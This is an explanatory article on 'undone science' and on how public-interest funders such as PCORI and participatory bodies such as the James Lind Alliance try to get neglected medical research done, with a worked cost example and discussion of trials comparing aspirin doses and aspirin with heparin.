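# Public-Interest Funders and Participatory Priority-Setting as Remedies for Neglected Research

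## Why does useful research go unfunded, and what can a public funder change?

"Undone science" is a term from the sociology of science for research that people outside a field's powerful institutions want and would find useful, but that those institutions leave unfunded or ignore. Typical examples are research on the health effects of industrial pollution and on the merits of treatments that nobody can patent. Governments, charities and patient groups have built several kinds of institution to get such research done. Public-interest funders, such as the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) in the United States, pay for research because the public needs the answer, whether or not any sponsor would profit from it. Other institutions change who picks the questions. The James Lind Alliance in Britain, for example, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on which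 questions most need an answer. Undone science is also a problem in research on artificial intelligence, where the companies that build the most capable systems control much of the access to them.

### What counts as undone science

In *General Science and Technology Studies*, an annotated list of writings, the sociologist David Hess dates the first detailed account of the idea to an unpublished 1998 conference paper. *Science Studies and Activism* (Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2002) gave an early published version. It described socially relevant topics that are understudied, often because no group has "both money and interest" in them. Its examples include less toxic industrial chemistry, alternative cancer treatments and nonviolent national defence.

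*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) gives the fullest account. It defines undone science as research that social movements or civil society organisations think could bring broad social benefit, but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. It argues that elites set the agenda for both public and private funders and that, because research is also increasingly expensive, science tends to follow the assumptions and material interests of privileged groups. The paper stresses that this is only a tendency, since funders differ, elites disagree among themselves, scientists have some independence, and some projects need no outside money. It draws on four small studies based on interviews and fieldwork, three of them about health and the environment, and leaves open how far the pattern extends to other fields.

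*Undone Science and Smart Cities* (Hess, 2022) narrowed the definition of undone science to missing research that someone can specify and that reformers request while claiming to speak for a broad public interest. The second condition separates undone science from ordinary gaps in a field's knowledge. In Hess's example, wireless electricity meters, utilities accepted that they needed more research on privacy because customers would refuse the meters without it. Campaigners also wanted research on the health effects of the meters' radio emissions, but industry and government tended to dismiss that concern.

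They may have been right to dismiss it. One Californian utility maintained that emissions from meters with the radio switched off were far below the federal safety limit. Funders with fixed budgets regularly turn down useful projects, and a study isn't worth its cost just because a campaigner wants it. Frickel and colleagues describe this kind of disagreement with two terms from the sociologist Matthias Gross. A movement can see a gap as "nonknowledge", a known unknown worth pursuing, while researchers see the same gap as "negative knowledge", which is not worth pursuing or is dangerous. Woodhouse and colleagues concede that nobody can conclusively prove an imbalance in research, because there is no formula for the right balance.

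An outsider can still check whether anyone compared the question with others competing for the same money, using stated criteria, and whether the people making the comparison stood to lose from the answer. A question that lost a fair comparison has already been given proper consideration. If nobody compared it with others, or if only people with a stake in the answer dismissed it, it is a candidate for undone science, though it may still be a poor question.

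Taboos, as well as lack of money, can keep research from happening, and groups other than elites can create them. One of the four studies in Frickel and colleagues drew on interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they would not do. Some alcohol researchers wanted to run trials that teach alcoholics to drink moderately. They held back because Alcoholics Anonymous had succeeded in defining treatment as lifelong abstinence, which made the subject taboo, and a new grant programme would not have removed their fear of studying it.

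### Why nobody pays: an example in numbers

Suppose 400,000 people in a country take a daily pill for the same chronic condition. Half take drug A and half take drug B. Both are off-patent, meaning that any qualified manufacturer may sell a copy, and both are cheap. Nobody knows which works better. A trial to find out would cost £10 million. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Suppose there is a 25% chance that drug A is better, a 25% chance that drug B is better, and a 50% chance that they are equally good. If one is better, it prevents one extra hospital admission a year for every 100 patients, so moving the 200,000 people on the worse drug to the better one avoids 2,000 admissions a year. At £5,000 each, that saves £10 million a year, or £100 million over ten years. Because there is only a 50% chance that the drugs differ, the expected saving is £50 million, five times the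 cost of the trial.

Five manufacturers sell each drug in equal shares, and each makes £2 profit per patient per year. A firm that sells A has 40,000 patients and earns £80,000 a year. Over ten years, it gains £800,000 if A wins, because its sales double, and loses £800,000 if B wins, because it loses its whole market. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the firm's expected gain from the trial is zero, even before it contributes to the £10 million cost.

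| Who might pay the £10 million | What they would gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| One maker of drug A | £0 on average, with a one-in-four risk of losing its market |
| All five makers of B together, already certain that B will win | £4 million |
| An insurer covering a tenth of the patients | £5 million on average |
| The whole health system | £50 million on average |

The insurer's example shows why buyers do not fund the research that sellers will not. The insurer would pay the whole cost and get a tenth of the benefit, while its competitors could read the published result for free. Only a body acting for all the patients would gain more than it spent.

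Companies behave much as this arithmetic suggests. The Market Shaping Accelerator (2024), a University of Chicago group that designs financial rewards for innovation, says a drug's price falls by about 80 per cent within five years of generic copies appearing. A company can patent a new use for an old drug, but Market Shaping Accelerator (2025) calls such a patent essentially impossible to enforce. The group's *From Concept to Policy* (2025) attributes this to doctors prescribing by drug name without stating the condition, and pharmacies often handing over the cheapest version. It also cites a study in which the likelihood of a company investing in new uses fell to near zero once generic competition began. Companies are further deterred because a new trial may reveal unnoticed side effects, which Duke-Margolis (2025), a health policy institute at Duke University, lists among the liability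 risks.

Those findings concern new uses for old drugs. Older evidence on comparisons between rival treatments points the same way. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (2019) cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own products, or a different dose of the same drug. Treatments that no company owns are even more neglected. *Randomised trials in context* (2015) gives the example of exercise for depression, which has been tested in few trials despite some evidence that it works about as well as drugs.

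Hospitals and universities do study old drugs, though. In the five years after generic versions of a drug arrive, they run more trials of it than the original maker ran in its busiest five years beforehand, according to GaBI Online's *New insights into the amount of R&D for new uses*. King's College London's *Hospitals and universities repurposing drugs at 90% lower cost* (2026) describes late-stage trials at these institutions with funded costs up to 90 per cent below industry's. The gap in research is therefore narrower than commercial incentives alone would suggest. However, a count of trials does not show whether they were large enough to give clear answers, and some promising drugs still wait to be tested. *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, found that investment in clinical trials tracked patent ownership at least as closely as the quality of the evidence.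 Bumetanide, an old drug with one of the strongest cases on paper, waited several years for a trial in patients, while a proprietary compound with a commercial sponsor went into a large international trial.

Researchers disagree more about whether industry money also shapes universities' research agendas. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* (2021) lists studies on both sides and criticises them for relying on case studies or on asking people, such as researchers and university authorities, who may not notice what has influenced their choices. Internal company records are better evidence. *Scientific Meetings in Medical Oncology* (2026) summarises a scoping review of 36 studies on sponsorship and research agendas. Seven of those studies used such records and uncovered tactics for steering whole areas of research towards topics that suited the industry's legal and policy positions.

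### From question to use

Paying for the trial of A and B would not by itself save anyone £50 million. Someone has to ask the question and someone has to fund the study. Researchers then need access to data or subjects, and they have to finish the study and publish it. Someone then has to act on the result. A remedy can fail at any of these steps.

People who would benefit from the answer to a research question do not always think it is their place to ask it. Sahra Gibbon, who co-wrote *Undone Science*, spent several years doing fieldwork at a leading British breast cancer research charity, including more than 45 interviews and five focus groups. Very few of the women involved saw their role as influencing what the charity studied, and many worried about "stepping on the toes of the scientists". A marginal group of campaigners saw the possible environmental causes of breast cancer as undone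 science, but most of the others considered them a low priority.

Besides money, researchers need access to drugs and trial data. *A Regulatory Roadmap for Repurposing* (2024) reports that researchers cannot develop new uses for some drugs because the company that holds the marketing authorisation will not supply the drug or collaborate. *Overcoming barriers to off-patent drug repurposing* (2025) describes limited access to data from companies' failed trials as a barrier to spotting such uses. The trial of A and B would be easier to arrange because anyone can buy both pills, so the researchers would mainly need clinics willing to enrol patients.

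Funding problems also end some studies early, and the money already spent on them can then produce little. *Repurposing radiosensitising medicines for radiotherapy* (2024) looked at existing medicines that might make tumours more vulnerable to radiation, and identified five trials that ended early for this reason. Only two reported results. One had too few patients to show whether the drug helped, and the other never established the highest dose that patients could tolerate.

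Research can also go unused after it is done. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, people living beside refineries in Louisiana collected air samples in cheap devices known as buckets. In 2001 activists announced that a sample from New Sarpy contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene. State officials rejected such comparisons because the legal limits were averages over eight hours or a year, while a bucket fills in minutes. They had a point, but residents wanted to know what short bursts of pollution were doing to them, and there was no standard for bursts against which to judge the measurements. After residents' samples in the nearby town of Norco showed very high concentrations, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme there in 2002, but it too measured long-term averages. Frickel and colleagues add that finished work can also carry a stigma, which may damage the scientists who produced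 it.

If each of the five links held four times in five, independently of the others, about 33 per cent of questions would make it from start to finish. A funder that made payment certain and changed nothing else would raise that to 41 per cent. The trial of A and B is also sensitive to the last link. If only a fifth of the patients on the worse drug switched, the expected saving would drop to £10 million and the trial would break even.

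### Changing who pays and changing who chooses

A public-interest funder addresses the payment link. It can afford the trial of A and B because it counts savings across the whole health system. But it does not automatically choose different research questions. If a field's senior scientists decide how the money is spent, the funder will overlook the same questions they do.

Participatory priority-setting gives the people who live with a problem a say in which questions researchers take up first. An early form, the science shop, began in the Netherlands in the 1970s. *Science Shops as key intermediary structures* (2024) describes how community groups brought questions to a university, where students worked on them for free under the supervision of senior researchers. Free student labour can support a small local study but not a £10 million trial, and a list of priorities has no effect on research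 until someone with a budget adopts it. Participatory priority-setting and public-interest funding therefore depend on each other more than their separate histories might suggest. Critics further to the left would say that both leave the underlying problem in place. In *Science as Social Struggle*, a review of Hess's 2016 book on the subject, Syed Raza complains that Hess treats capitalism as mere background when, in Raza's view, it is what marginalises everything unprofitable.

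How a funder gives out its money also affects which gaps it can fill. In responsive funding, researchers propose the questions and the funder chooses among the proposals. In commissioned research, the funder sets the question and invites researchers to answer it. Responsive funding draws on knowledge that researchers have and the funder lacks. But the trial of A and B happens only if some researcher finds it interesting enough to propose, and comparing two old pills may do little for a career. Commissioning removes that obstacle, but the funder may pick a bad question or one that nobody can answer. Critics of the chlorine industry, for example, argued that regulators could never test thousands of chlorinated chemicals one at a time, so each call for more testing only sustained a system bound to fail.

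The Market Shaping Accelerator favours adding a reward that a government pays only after success, because grant funders have to pick winners in advance and companies may know of promising uses that funders have missed. Such a reward could suit the search for new uses, but it is a poor fit for the comparison of A and B. Finding that the two are equally good would be valuable, and a prize for a successful new use would pay nothing for that finding.

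Whatever the method, a grant achieves something only to the extent that it produces research that would not have happened without it, which is called its additionality. Evaluators cannot observe what would have happened otherwise, so they infer it, for instance by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a grant. In the hospital trials, for example, if a group of hospitals would have compared A with B anyway, a £10 million grant for the same study only moves a cost from one public budget to another.

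Four tests follow for any institution that sets out to fill these gaps:

- Did it fund what sponsors avoided? This is the test of additionality, and a large budget is no evidence of passing it.
- Did the researchers finish the studies and publish them, including the ones with dull or unwelcome results?
- Did anyone use the results? A change in what doctors prescribe or regulators permit counts for more here than citations by other researchers.
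- Did the funder survive? In the example, a win for B costs the five makers of A £4 million over ten years, and they will know exactly who paid for the trial. The £100 million that it saves comes to £25 a year for each patient, and few of them will ever hear of it.

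## Has PCORI paid for the medical comparisons that companies avoid?

In the 2010 Affordable Care Act, the US Congress authorised PCORI to fund comparative effectiveness research. These studies, like the trial of drugs A and B, compare two or more existing treatments or ways of giving care to learn which works better, and for whom. PCORI has paid for comparisons that no company had a reason to fund. It is less clear whether it has funded enough of the ones companies would most dislike, and there is little evidence that its results change medical practice.

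### The bargain in the 2010 law

PCORI is a nonprofit corporation and legally not part of the government. Under federal law (the U.S. Code), it draws on a dedicated trust fund, so Congress does not have to approve its funding each year. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care, an advocacy coalition, lists three sources for the fund: the Treasury, the trust funds of Medicare (the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people), and a yearly fee that private insurers and employers with their own health plans pay for each person they cover. The fee is the largest source and raised $252 million in 2016. It started at $1 per person in fiscal year 2013, doubled the next year and reached $2.26 in 2017.

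A fee of this kind is an earmarked levy, a compulsory charge whose proceeds may go only to a stated purpose. It removes the obstacle the insurer faced in the earlier example, because every insurer has to pay the fee for each of its members and none can leave the others to pay.

PCORI's authority to make new awards expired at the end of September 2019. That December, Congress extended funding for its trust fund through fiscal year 2029 (Congressional Research Service, *Funding for ACA-Established Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund (PCORTF) Extended Through FY2029*, 2020).

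A Board of Governors with 21 to 23 members runs the institute. Two seats belong to the directors of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, and of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a smaller body in the health department that studies how care is delivered. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, appoints the rest:

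- seven members for doctors, nurses, hospitals and other providers
- three for patients and consumers
- three for makers of drugs, devices and diagnostic tests
- three to five for insurers and employers
- two for federal or state government
- one for independent health researchers

Manufacturers therefore have as many seats as patients, though neither group comes close to a majority. Members must recuse themselves from a decision about a study if, for example, they or a close relative receive more than $10,000 a year from companies whose products the study would test. PCORI may not accept gifts or donations.

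These features reflect a compromise. Research that compares treatments can save money, because a finding that an expensive treatment is no better than a cheap one gives an insurer grounds to stop paying for it. This was both the research's appeal and the main objection to it. Congress gave PCORI a secure income but also gave board seats to the groups that might lose from its findings. The law lets PCORI study which treatment works better, but its published findings may not contain practice guidelines or recommendations about coverage, payment or policy. The original clause required only that nobody treat the findings as mandates, but a later part of the same Act replaced it with this stricter rule.

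The best-known limit concerns the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a score for the person's health, where 1 means full health and 0 means death, so two years at a score of 0.5 make one QALY. Health systems that use the measure, as England's does, divide a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings and compare the answer with a threshold. Suppose that a treatment costs $600,000 and adds ten years of life. For people in full health it costs $60,000 per QALY. For people whose disability puts their score at 0.6, the same ten years count as six QALYs and cost $100,000 each. A threshold of $80,000 would then approve the treatment for a disease of otherwise healthy people and refuse it for a disease of disabled people. (These figures are invented.)

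The U.S. Code's *Limitations on certain uses of comparative clinical effectiveness research* forbids PCORI to use a dollars-per-QALY threshold to establish which care is cost-effective or recommended, and forbids Medicare to use one to decide what to cover. Medicare may consider PCORI's findings only through an open process with public comment, and the law does not authorize it to refuse coverage solely because of them.

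The limit would hardly matter for A and B, which are both cheap, but it would matter for a new drug that works slightly better than A and costs twenty times as much. PCORI could pay for a trial showing how many hospital admissions the new drug prevents, but not for an analysis of whether the improvement justifies the price. GAO's *Comparative Effectiveness Research* (2025), the latest audit required by law at least every five years, notes that PCORI's own policy rules out cost-effectiveness studies altogether. The 2019 renewal loosened the limit a little by requiring PCORI's studies to take account of economic effects where appropriate, including patients' out-of-pocket costs, lost working time and later use of care.

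The two sides never fully accepted the bargain. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, proposed that Medicare and private insurers make more use of comparative research. Tony Coelho, a former congressman who chaired the Partnership to Improve Patient Care, objected in *Patient-Centeredness, Comparative Effectiveness, and Value* (2015) that this would limit patients' choices based on what suits the average patient. The objection has some merit, since a drug that works less well on average may still be better for some patients. But researchers can look for such groups in a good trial, and PCORI is already required by law to design its studies with them in mind.

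### How a topic becomes a funded study

The board sets national priorities and then a research agenda. By law, it must consider how common and how serious a disease is, where evidence is missing, and what patients need. For the agenda, it must also weigh what a type of research would cost against how useful the answer would be, as in the example of A and B. The public has 45 to 60 days to comment on the drafts. The board then adopts them by majority vote, a task it may not delegate.

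PCORI began with responsive funding, in which researchers propose a question that they must develop with patients and other interested people. PCORI's *Physician Roundtable* (2016), a set of slides for doctors, counted 321 such studies in progress, worth $554 million. PCORI also commissions research on topics that patients, clinicians, insurers and manufacturers help to rank. In 2016, for instance, it offered up to $50 million for comparisons of treatments for multiple sclerosis.

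Whichever route a topic takes, researchers must recruit partners, usually including patients, before they apply, and must explain in the application how they would spread the results. A review panel then scores the proposal. Patients sit on these panels as full members with the same power to score as the scientists. The criteria include patient-centredness and the quality of the partnership as well as technical merit.

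PCORI funds research through contracts instead of grants, which gives it more control over the work. Researchers report progress every six months against agreed milestones, then submit a final report for peer review by PCORI. PCORI publishes the report with summaries for the public and for health professionals, which makes it hard for a team to withhold an uninteresting result.

The rules are also a burden. GAO examined six studies and interviewed researchers from five of them. All of these researchers found the reporting requirements hard to meet, though some said peer review had improved their reports. Researchers from four of the six studies had to replace a partner. Some partners hadn't expected the work to take so long, and others didn't understand what they should contribute. Partners sometimes suggested changes that the budget couldn't cover. GAO warns that these six studies may not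 be typical of the others.

Studies that involve patients do seem to measure different outcomes. *How different is research done by the Patient-centered Outcomes Research Institute*, published in 2019, compared PCORI's studies in mental health and cancer with NIH studies in the same fields and 11 comparative studies funded by AHRQ. The researchers sampled the main outcomes and counted each as patient-centred if it was something patients would notice and care about, such as survival or symptoms, rather than a laboratory value. They judged 37 of PCORI's 42 outcomes to be patient-centred, compared with 12 of AHRQ's 22 and 12 of the NIH's 67.

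The comparison with the NIH probably makes PCORI look better than it should. The trial registry had no label for NIH studies that compared treatments already in use, so the researchers had to identify them indirectly. The NIH sample was also mostly observational studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatment. The researchers concede that an unbiased comparison of the funders was impossible. AHRQ's studies are a closer match to PCORI's, but there were only 11.

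### What the money has bought

By December 2024 PCORI had funded 950 studies, according to GAO. Researchers had completed 584 and were still working on the other 366. A study takes between one and seven years to finish, pass peer review and reach the public, and the average is about five. Mental and behavioural health had received the most money, about $1.3 billion for 271 studies, followed by cardiovascular disease with $1 billion for 192. Cancer had received $571 million for 148. (GAO counted some studies under more than one condition.)

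In January 2026 PCORI put its total awards since 2010 at more than $4.5 billion, including data networks and other supporting projects as well as studies. In the same announcement it committed $156 million to new research, including 13 comparative studies, and another $134 million to PCORnet, a network that lets researchers find and follow patients through the electronic records of many health systems. GAO's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute* (2026) reports that the institute's outside auditors gave its 2025 accounts a clean opinion, but that audit did not assess whether PCORI chose the right questions. Two of its largest trials, both about aspirin, give a better idea of that.

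### ADAPTABLE: two doses of aspirin

Doctors advise most people with diseased arteries to take aspirin every day to reduce the risk of dangerous clots. American tablets commonly contain either 81 or 325 milligrams. European guidelines recommended a low dose for stable patients, but American guidelines made no firm recommendation on dose. In 2014 a national registry showed that about 60 per cent of American heart attack patients left hospital on the higher dose, and that the proportion varied enormously between hospitals.

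PCORI awarded $18.2 million in 2015 for a trial to settle the question of aspirin dosing, which Jones, Mulder and colleagues (2021) describe in *Comparative Effectiveness of Aspirin Dosing in Cardiovascular Disease*. The researchers searched electronic records at 40 centres and one health plan for suitable patients and approached about 450,000 of them, of whom 15,076 joined. Most took part through a website, where they gave consent and learned their randomly assigned dose. They bought the tablets themselves from an ordinary shop, made no clinic visits for the trial after enrolling, and received $25 for taking part. Nine patients helped design the study and guided it throughout.

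This approach kept the cost to about $1,200 per patient, not counting what PCORI had already spent on building PCORnet. Recruitment was still slow, and partly for that reason the researchers cut their target from 20,000 patients to 15,000 in 2017.

Each group had about 7,540 patients. After a median of 26 months, 590 in the low-dose group and 569 in the high-dose group had died or been admitted to hospital with a heart attack or stroke. The result is statistically compatible with anything from a 9 per cent lower risk on the low dose to a 14 per cent higher one. Serious bleeding was rare in both groups, with 53 cases on the low dose and 44 on the high.

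Dose switching seriously weakened the trial, however. Patients knew which dose they were taking, and 42 per cent of those assigned to the high dose switched at some point, compared with 7 per cent of those assigned to the low one. Many people in both groups were therefore taking the same dose for much of the trial, which would hide any real difference between the doses. When the researchers reanalysed the data by the dose people actually took, those on 81 milligrams had a 25 per cent higher risk. That analysis is also unreliable, since patients who fall ill or start to bleed may change their dose as a result. ADAPTABLE is good evidence about what happens when doctors recommend one dose or the other, but weaker evidence about the effects of taking each dose.

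A company would be unlikely to pay for this trial. Aspirin is off-patent and costs very little, and a manufacturer can sell both strengths. A result favoring one dose would mainly lead existing customers to switch to it, whereas a result favoring drug A would bring its makers new customers. A finding that one dose caused more bleeding could also discourage people from taking aspirin at all.

The trial's answer may have been less useful by the time it arrived, because a large share of American patients had apparently already moved to the low dose of 81 milligrams. Of the participants who already took aspirin when they joined, 85 per cent were on that dose. The American College of Cardiology's *Aspirin Dosing* (2021) takes this as a sign that practice had changed since the registry collected its figures. The two groups differ somewhat, because the registry covered people who had just had a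 heart attack and most of the trial's volunteers had no recent one on record. The College concludes that the low dose is probably still the better choice for most patients, because they are more likely to keep taking it.

### PREVENT CLOT: aspirin or injections after a fracture

People with badly broken bones are at risk of blood clots in the legs, which can travel to the lungs and kill. Guidelines recommended preventing them with low-molecular-weight heparin, a blood thinner that patients inject under the skin. Aspirin is cheaper and comes as a pill, and patients strongly preferred it if it worked as well. Trials had suggested that it did after hip and knee replacements, but few had tested it after fractures.

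In 2016, PCORI awarded $11.2 million, or about $900 for each of the 12,211 patients, for a trial that directly compared aspirin with low-molecular-weight heparin for preventing blood clots after a fracture. O'Toole, Stein and colleagues (2023) report the results from 21 trauma centres in the United States and Canada in *Aspirin or Low-Molecular-Weight Heparin for Thromboprophylaxis after a Fracture*. The patients had a broken pelvis, or a broken arm or leg that needed surgery. They were randomly assigned to receive either aspirin or enoxaparin, a common low-molecular-weight heparin, twice a day in hospital. After discharge, each hospital followed its own rules on how long to continue treatment.

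The researchers wanted to show that aspirin was not meaningfully worse, which statisticians call non-inferiority. They had to decide in advance how much worse it could be, and after surveying patients and surgeons, they chose a margin of 0.75 percentage points in the death rate at 90 days.

| Outcome within 90 days | Aspirin | Heparin |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.78% | 0.73% |
| Non-fatal clot in the lungs | 1.49% | 1.49% |
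| Clot in a deep vein | 2.51% | 1.71% |
| Bleeding complication | 13.72% | 14.27% |

The difference in deaths was 0.05 percentage points, and the confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the data, reached up to 0.38. Aspirin passed because this was well inside the margin of 0.75 points. That margin was generous, since adding 0.75 points to the heparin group's death rate would double it. The trial could not rule out about four more deaths per 1,000 patients with aspirin, the upper end of the interval.

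Aspirin led to about eight more deep-vein clots per 1,000 patients. Deborah Stein, one of the trial's leaders, told Medical Brief that the difference came from clots lower in the leg, which are thought to matter less and often need no treatment. The trial data broadly support her explanation of the difference, since the gap in clots higher up the leg was smaller and could have been due to chance.

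The average patient was 45. *Aspirin for Venous Thromboembolism Prevention in Orthopaedic Surgery*, a 2026 review, points out that this limits how well the trial's results apply to frail old people with broken hips, whose risk of clots is much higher. About a third of the patients also had a fracture in the arm or shoulder. *Aspirin vs. Low-Molecular-Weight Heparin in Orthopedic Trauma*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes two later analyses of higher-risk patients in the trial, neither of which found a significant difference in deaths. According to the same paper, American guidelines now suggest aspirin as an option after major orthopaedic surgery for patients at low or ordinary risk, but favour heparin for higher-risk trauma patients.

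Enoxaparin's makers had even less reason to fund this trial than the makers of drug A had in the invented example. Guidelines already favoured their type of drug, so showing that enoxaparin worked better would leave sales roughly unchanged, while showing that aspirin worked as well would give hospitals a reason to switch. Aspirin's makers stood to gain very little, because a typical patient went home with 42 low-dose tablets, enough for two a day for 21 days.

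Other funders might have paid for studies that companies would not. The NIH also funds large trials, and someone had already paid for trials of aspirin after joint replacement. AHRQ stopped funding new comparative studies once PCORI existed, so a little of PCORI's work replaced research that AHRQ might have supported. But PCORI's 950 studies far outnumber AHRQ's 11, and other funders seem unlikely to have taken on most of the difference.

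### Has PCORI steered clear of expensive drugs and devices?

Comparing aspirin doses is fairly safe for a public funder because, although no company would pay for the comparison, none would fight hard to stop it. The stronger complaint about PCORI is that it neglected comparisons that could cost a powerful industry a lot of money.

The Center for American Progress' *Re-Evaluating the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute* (2016) made this case after classifying every grant up to January of that year. Its authors included Ezekiel Emanuel, a doctor who had advised the Obama administration on health reform. They found that 51 per cent of PCORI's nearly $1.4 billion had gone to comparative effectiveness research, well below the 80 per cent that the Center had called for in 2014. The rest had gone to such things as communication tools, research methods and data networks. PCORI disputed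 the figures, and the Center published both sets:

| Measure | Center for American Progress | PCORI |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative research | 51% of funding | 71% of funding |
| Drugs | 4.4% of funding compared two or more drugs | 29% of studies in its treatment-comparison category involved a prescription drug |
| The 25 top-priority topics on a 2009 list from the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body | 16% of funding | At least one study on 72% of the topics |

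The Center and PCORI disagree about the first row because they define comparative research differently. The Center left out most studies of communication tools, education or decision aids for patients, while PCORI counted almost everything except methods and infrastructure. The legal definition is closer to PCORI's because it covers ways of managing and delivering care as well as drugs and devices. On drugs, the Center has the stronger argument, because a count of studies within one category shows little about where the money went, and a study can involve a drug without comparing it with another.

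The Center compared the 4.4 per cent with the 16.7 per cent of national health spending that goes on prescription drugs. The comparison is crude, because companies at least run trials of their own drugs. A funder of neglected comparisons might therefore reasonably spend more on things that nobody owns, such as talking therapies and ways of organising care. The Center's 2014 report found a gap that is harder to justify, as none of PCORI's grants at that point involved medical devices.

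The Center reported that some experts and stakeholders felt PCORI was reluctant to enter areas where it might provoke powerful industries. Their impression is not proof, since the spending pattern would look much the same if patients and doctors had simply ranked other topics higher. Joe Selby, then PCORI's executive director, gave roughly that explanation in PCORI's *Statement* (2016). He wrote that drug studies had recently increased because new treatments had raised new questions and the people who ranked the topics had noticed them, not because the leadership had decided to spend more on drugs. But manufacturers also help choose the topics, so by the standard set out earlier for undone science, it is not clear that the questions that lost out were considered fairly.

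PCORI did fund some comparisons with large commercial stakes, so it did not refuse every study that might offend industry. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care mentions a randomised study of oral drugs for hepatitis C, which were then notorious for their prices. The Center itself noted a $13.7 million trial of two drugs for chronic lung disease. It also welcomed new funding offers for studies of multiple sclerosis drugs, newer blood thinners and treatments for back pain, including spinal fusion surgery.

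The later evidence is mixed. In the 2019 comparison of funders, all 157 of PCORI's mental health and cancer studies were comparative, compared with 15 of 20 NIH studies in mental health and 6 of 20 in cancer. But 73 per cent of PCORI's mental health studies and 64 per cent of its cancer studies used "usual care" as a comparator, meaning whatever treatment patients would otherwise receive. Such studies can show whether a new service is worth adopting, but they are less useful to a doctor choosing between two drugs and less threatening to the companies that make them.

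The 13 studies that PCORI announced by January 2026 are similar. Their topics include sleep apnoea in people with Down syndrome, help for young adults with intellectual disabilities who are learning to travel alone, blood pressure after childbirth, and giving up smoking. Companies have neglected many of these questions, and families need the answers. The studies also cover inflammatory bowel disease, for which patented drugs are expensive enough that a manufacturer could lose a lot of money from an unfavourable result.

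### Getting results to doctors and patients

Congress gave the job of spreading PCORI's findings mainly to AHRQ, and the results have been meagre. GAO found that between 2016 and March 2025 the agency disseminated findings from 16 PCORI-funded studies, using a newsletter, social media, blog posts and emails. It helped apply the findings of one study through a project that supports doctors' practices in treating women's urinary incontinence without surgery.

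All 16 were systematic reviews, which gather and assess the existing studies on a question. PCORI recommended other studies to the agency for help with implementation, but officials turned them down. Some would have been impractical to put into effect. In other cases, the officials held that a single study, however good, is not strong enough evidence for a nationwide change in care. That rule is defensible because single trials sometimes mislead. But the law set up PCORI to run trials and relied on the agency to promote them, and the agency's standards excluded most of PCORI's output because it consists mostly of single studies.

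PCORI has its own programme for spreading results, which GAO's figures of 16 and one do not include. It has supported more than 100 dissemination projects and 80 implementation projects since December 2016, and in fiscal year 2024 it committed $73 million to such awards, 11 per cent of its total. Dissemination awards pay to make people aware of a finding. One funds a project to tell doctors about PREVENT CLOT through briefs, podcasts and social media. Implementation awards are much larger, at up to $3.5 million, and pay health systems to change what they do. Several have gone to systems trying to prescribe antibiotics more appropriately for children with respiratory infections.

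One researcher GAO interviewed said that the dissemination award did not cover the work it required. Two of the nine outside groups that GAO consulted, along with one researcher, suggested that PCORI work more closely with the medical societies that write treatment guidelines. PCORI could, for instance, fund trials on questions that guideline writers have already marked as unanswered. This would suit PCORI, which is not allowed to write guidelines itself, because the people who do write them would be waiting for the results.

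Nobody has yet measured how much all this has changed the care patients receive. PCORI generally met the targets for its 20 numerical performance measures between 2020 and 2024, but five of those measures count citations of its studies, which don't show whether doctors changed what they prescribe. AHRQ had been planning since 2020 to evaluate its own dissemination work. It had still not asked for bids in March 2025, when the health department announced that it would fold the agency into a new office. GAO recommended that the department complete the evaluation anyway, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

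## Do James Lind Alliance partnerships get patients' questions researched?

The James Lind Alliance, a small non-profit body in Britain, supports priority setting partnerships, in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition, usually ten of them. Unlike PCORI, which has a large research budget and gives drug and device makers seats on the board that controls it, the Alliance has no research budget and bars companies with a stake in the answers from funding the selection of questions. It has helped more than two hundred partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*. The partnerships' lists differ from what researchers were already studying. But in a count of 525 listed questions, only about one in six had led to funded research, and some of that research would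 probably have happened anyway.

### What patients ask for and what researchers test

The idea for the Alliance came partly from *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer* (Tallon, Chard and Dieppe, 2000), which compared the published research on osteoarthritis of the knee with what patients and clinicians wanted to know. The vast majority of the studies tested drugs, but patients, GPs, rheumatologists and physiotherapists had little enthusiasm for more drug trials. They wanted better evidence on physiotherapy, surgery, and ways of helping people cope with a chronic, painful condition.

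Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, made a similar comparison across many conditions. They took the 149 priorities of the first 14 partnerships, which finished between 2007 and 2013 and covered conditions from asthma and eczema to schizophrenia and stroke. These priorities mentioned 126 treatments. The researchers then drew random samples from an international register of trials that recruited in Britain and were registered between 2003 and 2012. The final samples contained 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials, and the researchers sorted the treatments into the same types.

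| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostic tests | 23% | about 30% | 11% |
| Everything else, such as exercise, talking therapies, education and the organisation of care | 59% | about 30% | 3% |

The commercial column is unsurprising because companies test what they can sell. In the non-commercial column, drugs still took up twice as large a share of trials as of the partnerships' priorities, even though charities and public funders have no product to sell. Crowe and colleagues suggest two reasons. Researchers seldom ask patients what they want to know, so some questions never occur to them. Drug trials are also easier to design and interpret than trials of a talking therapy or a new way of running a clinic, and a list of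 priorities doesn't change that.

The study has several weaknesses. It used a register of trials, which leaves out most research that uses other methods, and those methods may suit many non-drug questions better. The researchers counted treatments, so a trial with 30 patients counted as much as one with 15,000. Sally Crowe, one of the two people who sorted the treatments into types, had also helped to set up the Alliance.

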